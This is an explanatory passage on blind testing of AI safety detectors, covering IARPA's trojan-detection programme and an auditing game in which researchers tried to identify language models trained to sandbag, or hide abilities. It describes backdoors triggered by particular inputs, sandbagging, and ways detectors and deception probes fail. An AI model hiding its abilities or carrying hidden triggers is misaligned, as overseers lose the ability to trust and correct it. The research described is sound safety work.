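The US intelligence research agency IARPA organised such tests for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its programme to detect trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a neural network and triggers with a particular input. The detectors examined whole networks rather than conversations, but evaluating them raised the same problem. In each round, the research teams received networks labelled as clean or trojaned and submitted detectors as sealed software packages. The standards agency NIST ran them, without internet access, on networks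 that the teams never saw.

The teams could submit about twice a day and see their scores, so they could have gradually tuned their detectors to the hidden test set. To check for this, NIST kept a second hidden set, the holdout, and controlled when it was used. In the February 2021 round, which had 288 networks in each hidden set, Reese and colleagues found that detectors often did better on the training networks than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout. Limited feedback had evidently kept the damage from repeated testing small, as it had in Kaggle competitions.

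Detectors had more trouble with networks from other rounds. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round and poorly in both others. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and the last ones also worked well on one earlier round and reasonably on the other. Testing on the holdout could not have revealed these failures, because it came from the same round as the test set. An independent tester therefore has to supply different kinds of data as well as secret labels.

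Independent testing also takes a lot of resources. The organisers trained 19,264 networks for the programme. When they moved to large language models, one round had only 12 models for training and 12 for testing, and neither of the two detection rounds for these models had a holdout.

In a more recent blind test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of researchers examined five language models, two of which other researchers had trained to sandbag, or hide some of their abilities. The team did not know how many models were sandbagging, or which ones. Using transcripts, prompts and deception probes, they classified one of the five correctly. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get on average. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the team had caught one of the two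 sandbagging models without wrongly flagging any of the other three, so their success on the simpler models was a poor guide to how they would do on harder ones.

The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on the warning. The researchers had trouble checking what the probes had learned and deciding how high a score was suspicious. One harmless model looked deceptive compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set. A deployer who calibrates a probe on too few harmless conversations could also mistake a harmless model for a deceptive one.

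With one team and ten models over both rounds, the exercise can't establish an error rate, and the people who built the models were trying to make them hard to classify. But it did test whether people who don't know the answer can choose the right method and believe its output, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Once the models' identities were known, Taylor and colleagues tried further methods, and several looked promising. They caution that these results are not strong evidence that the team would have won with those methods under blind conditions.
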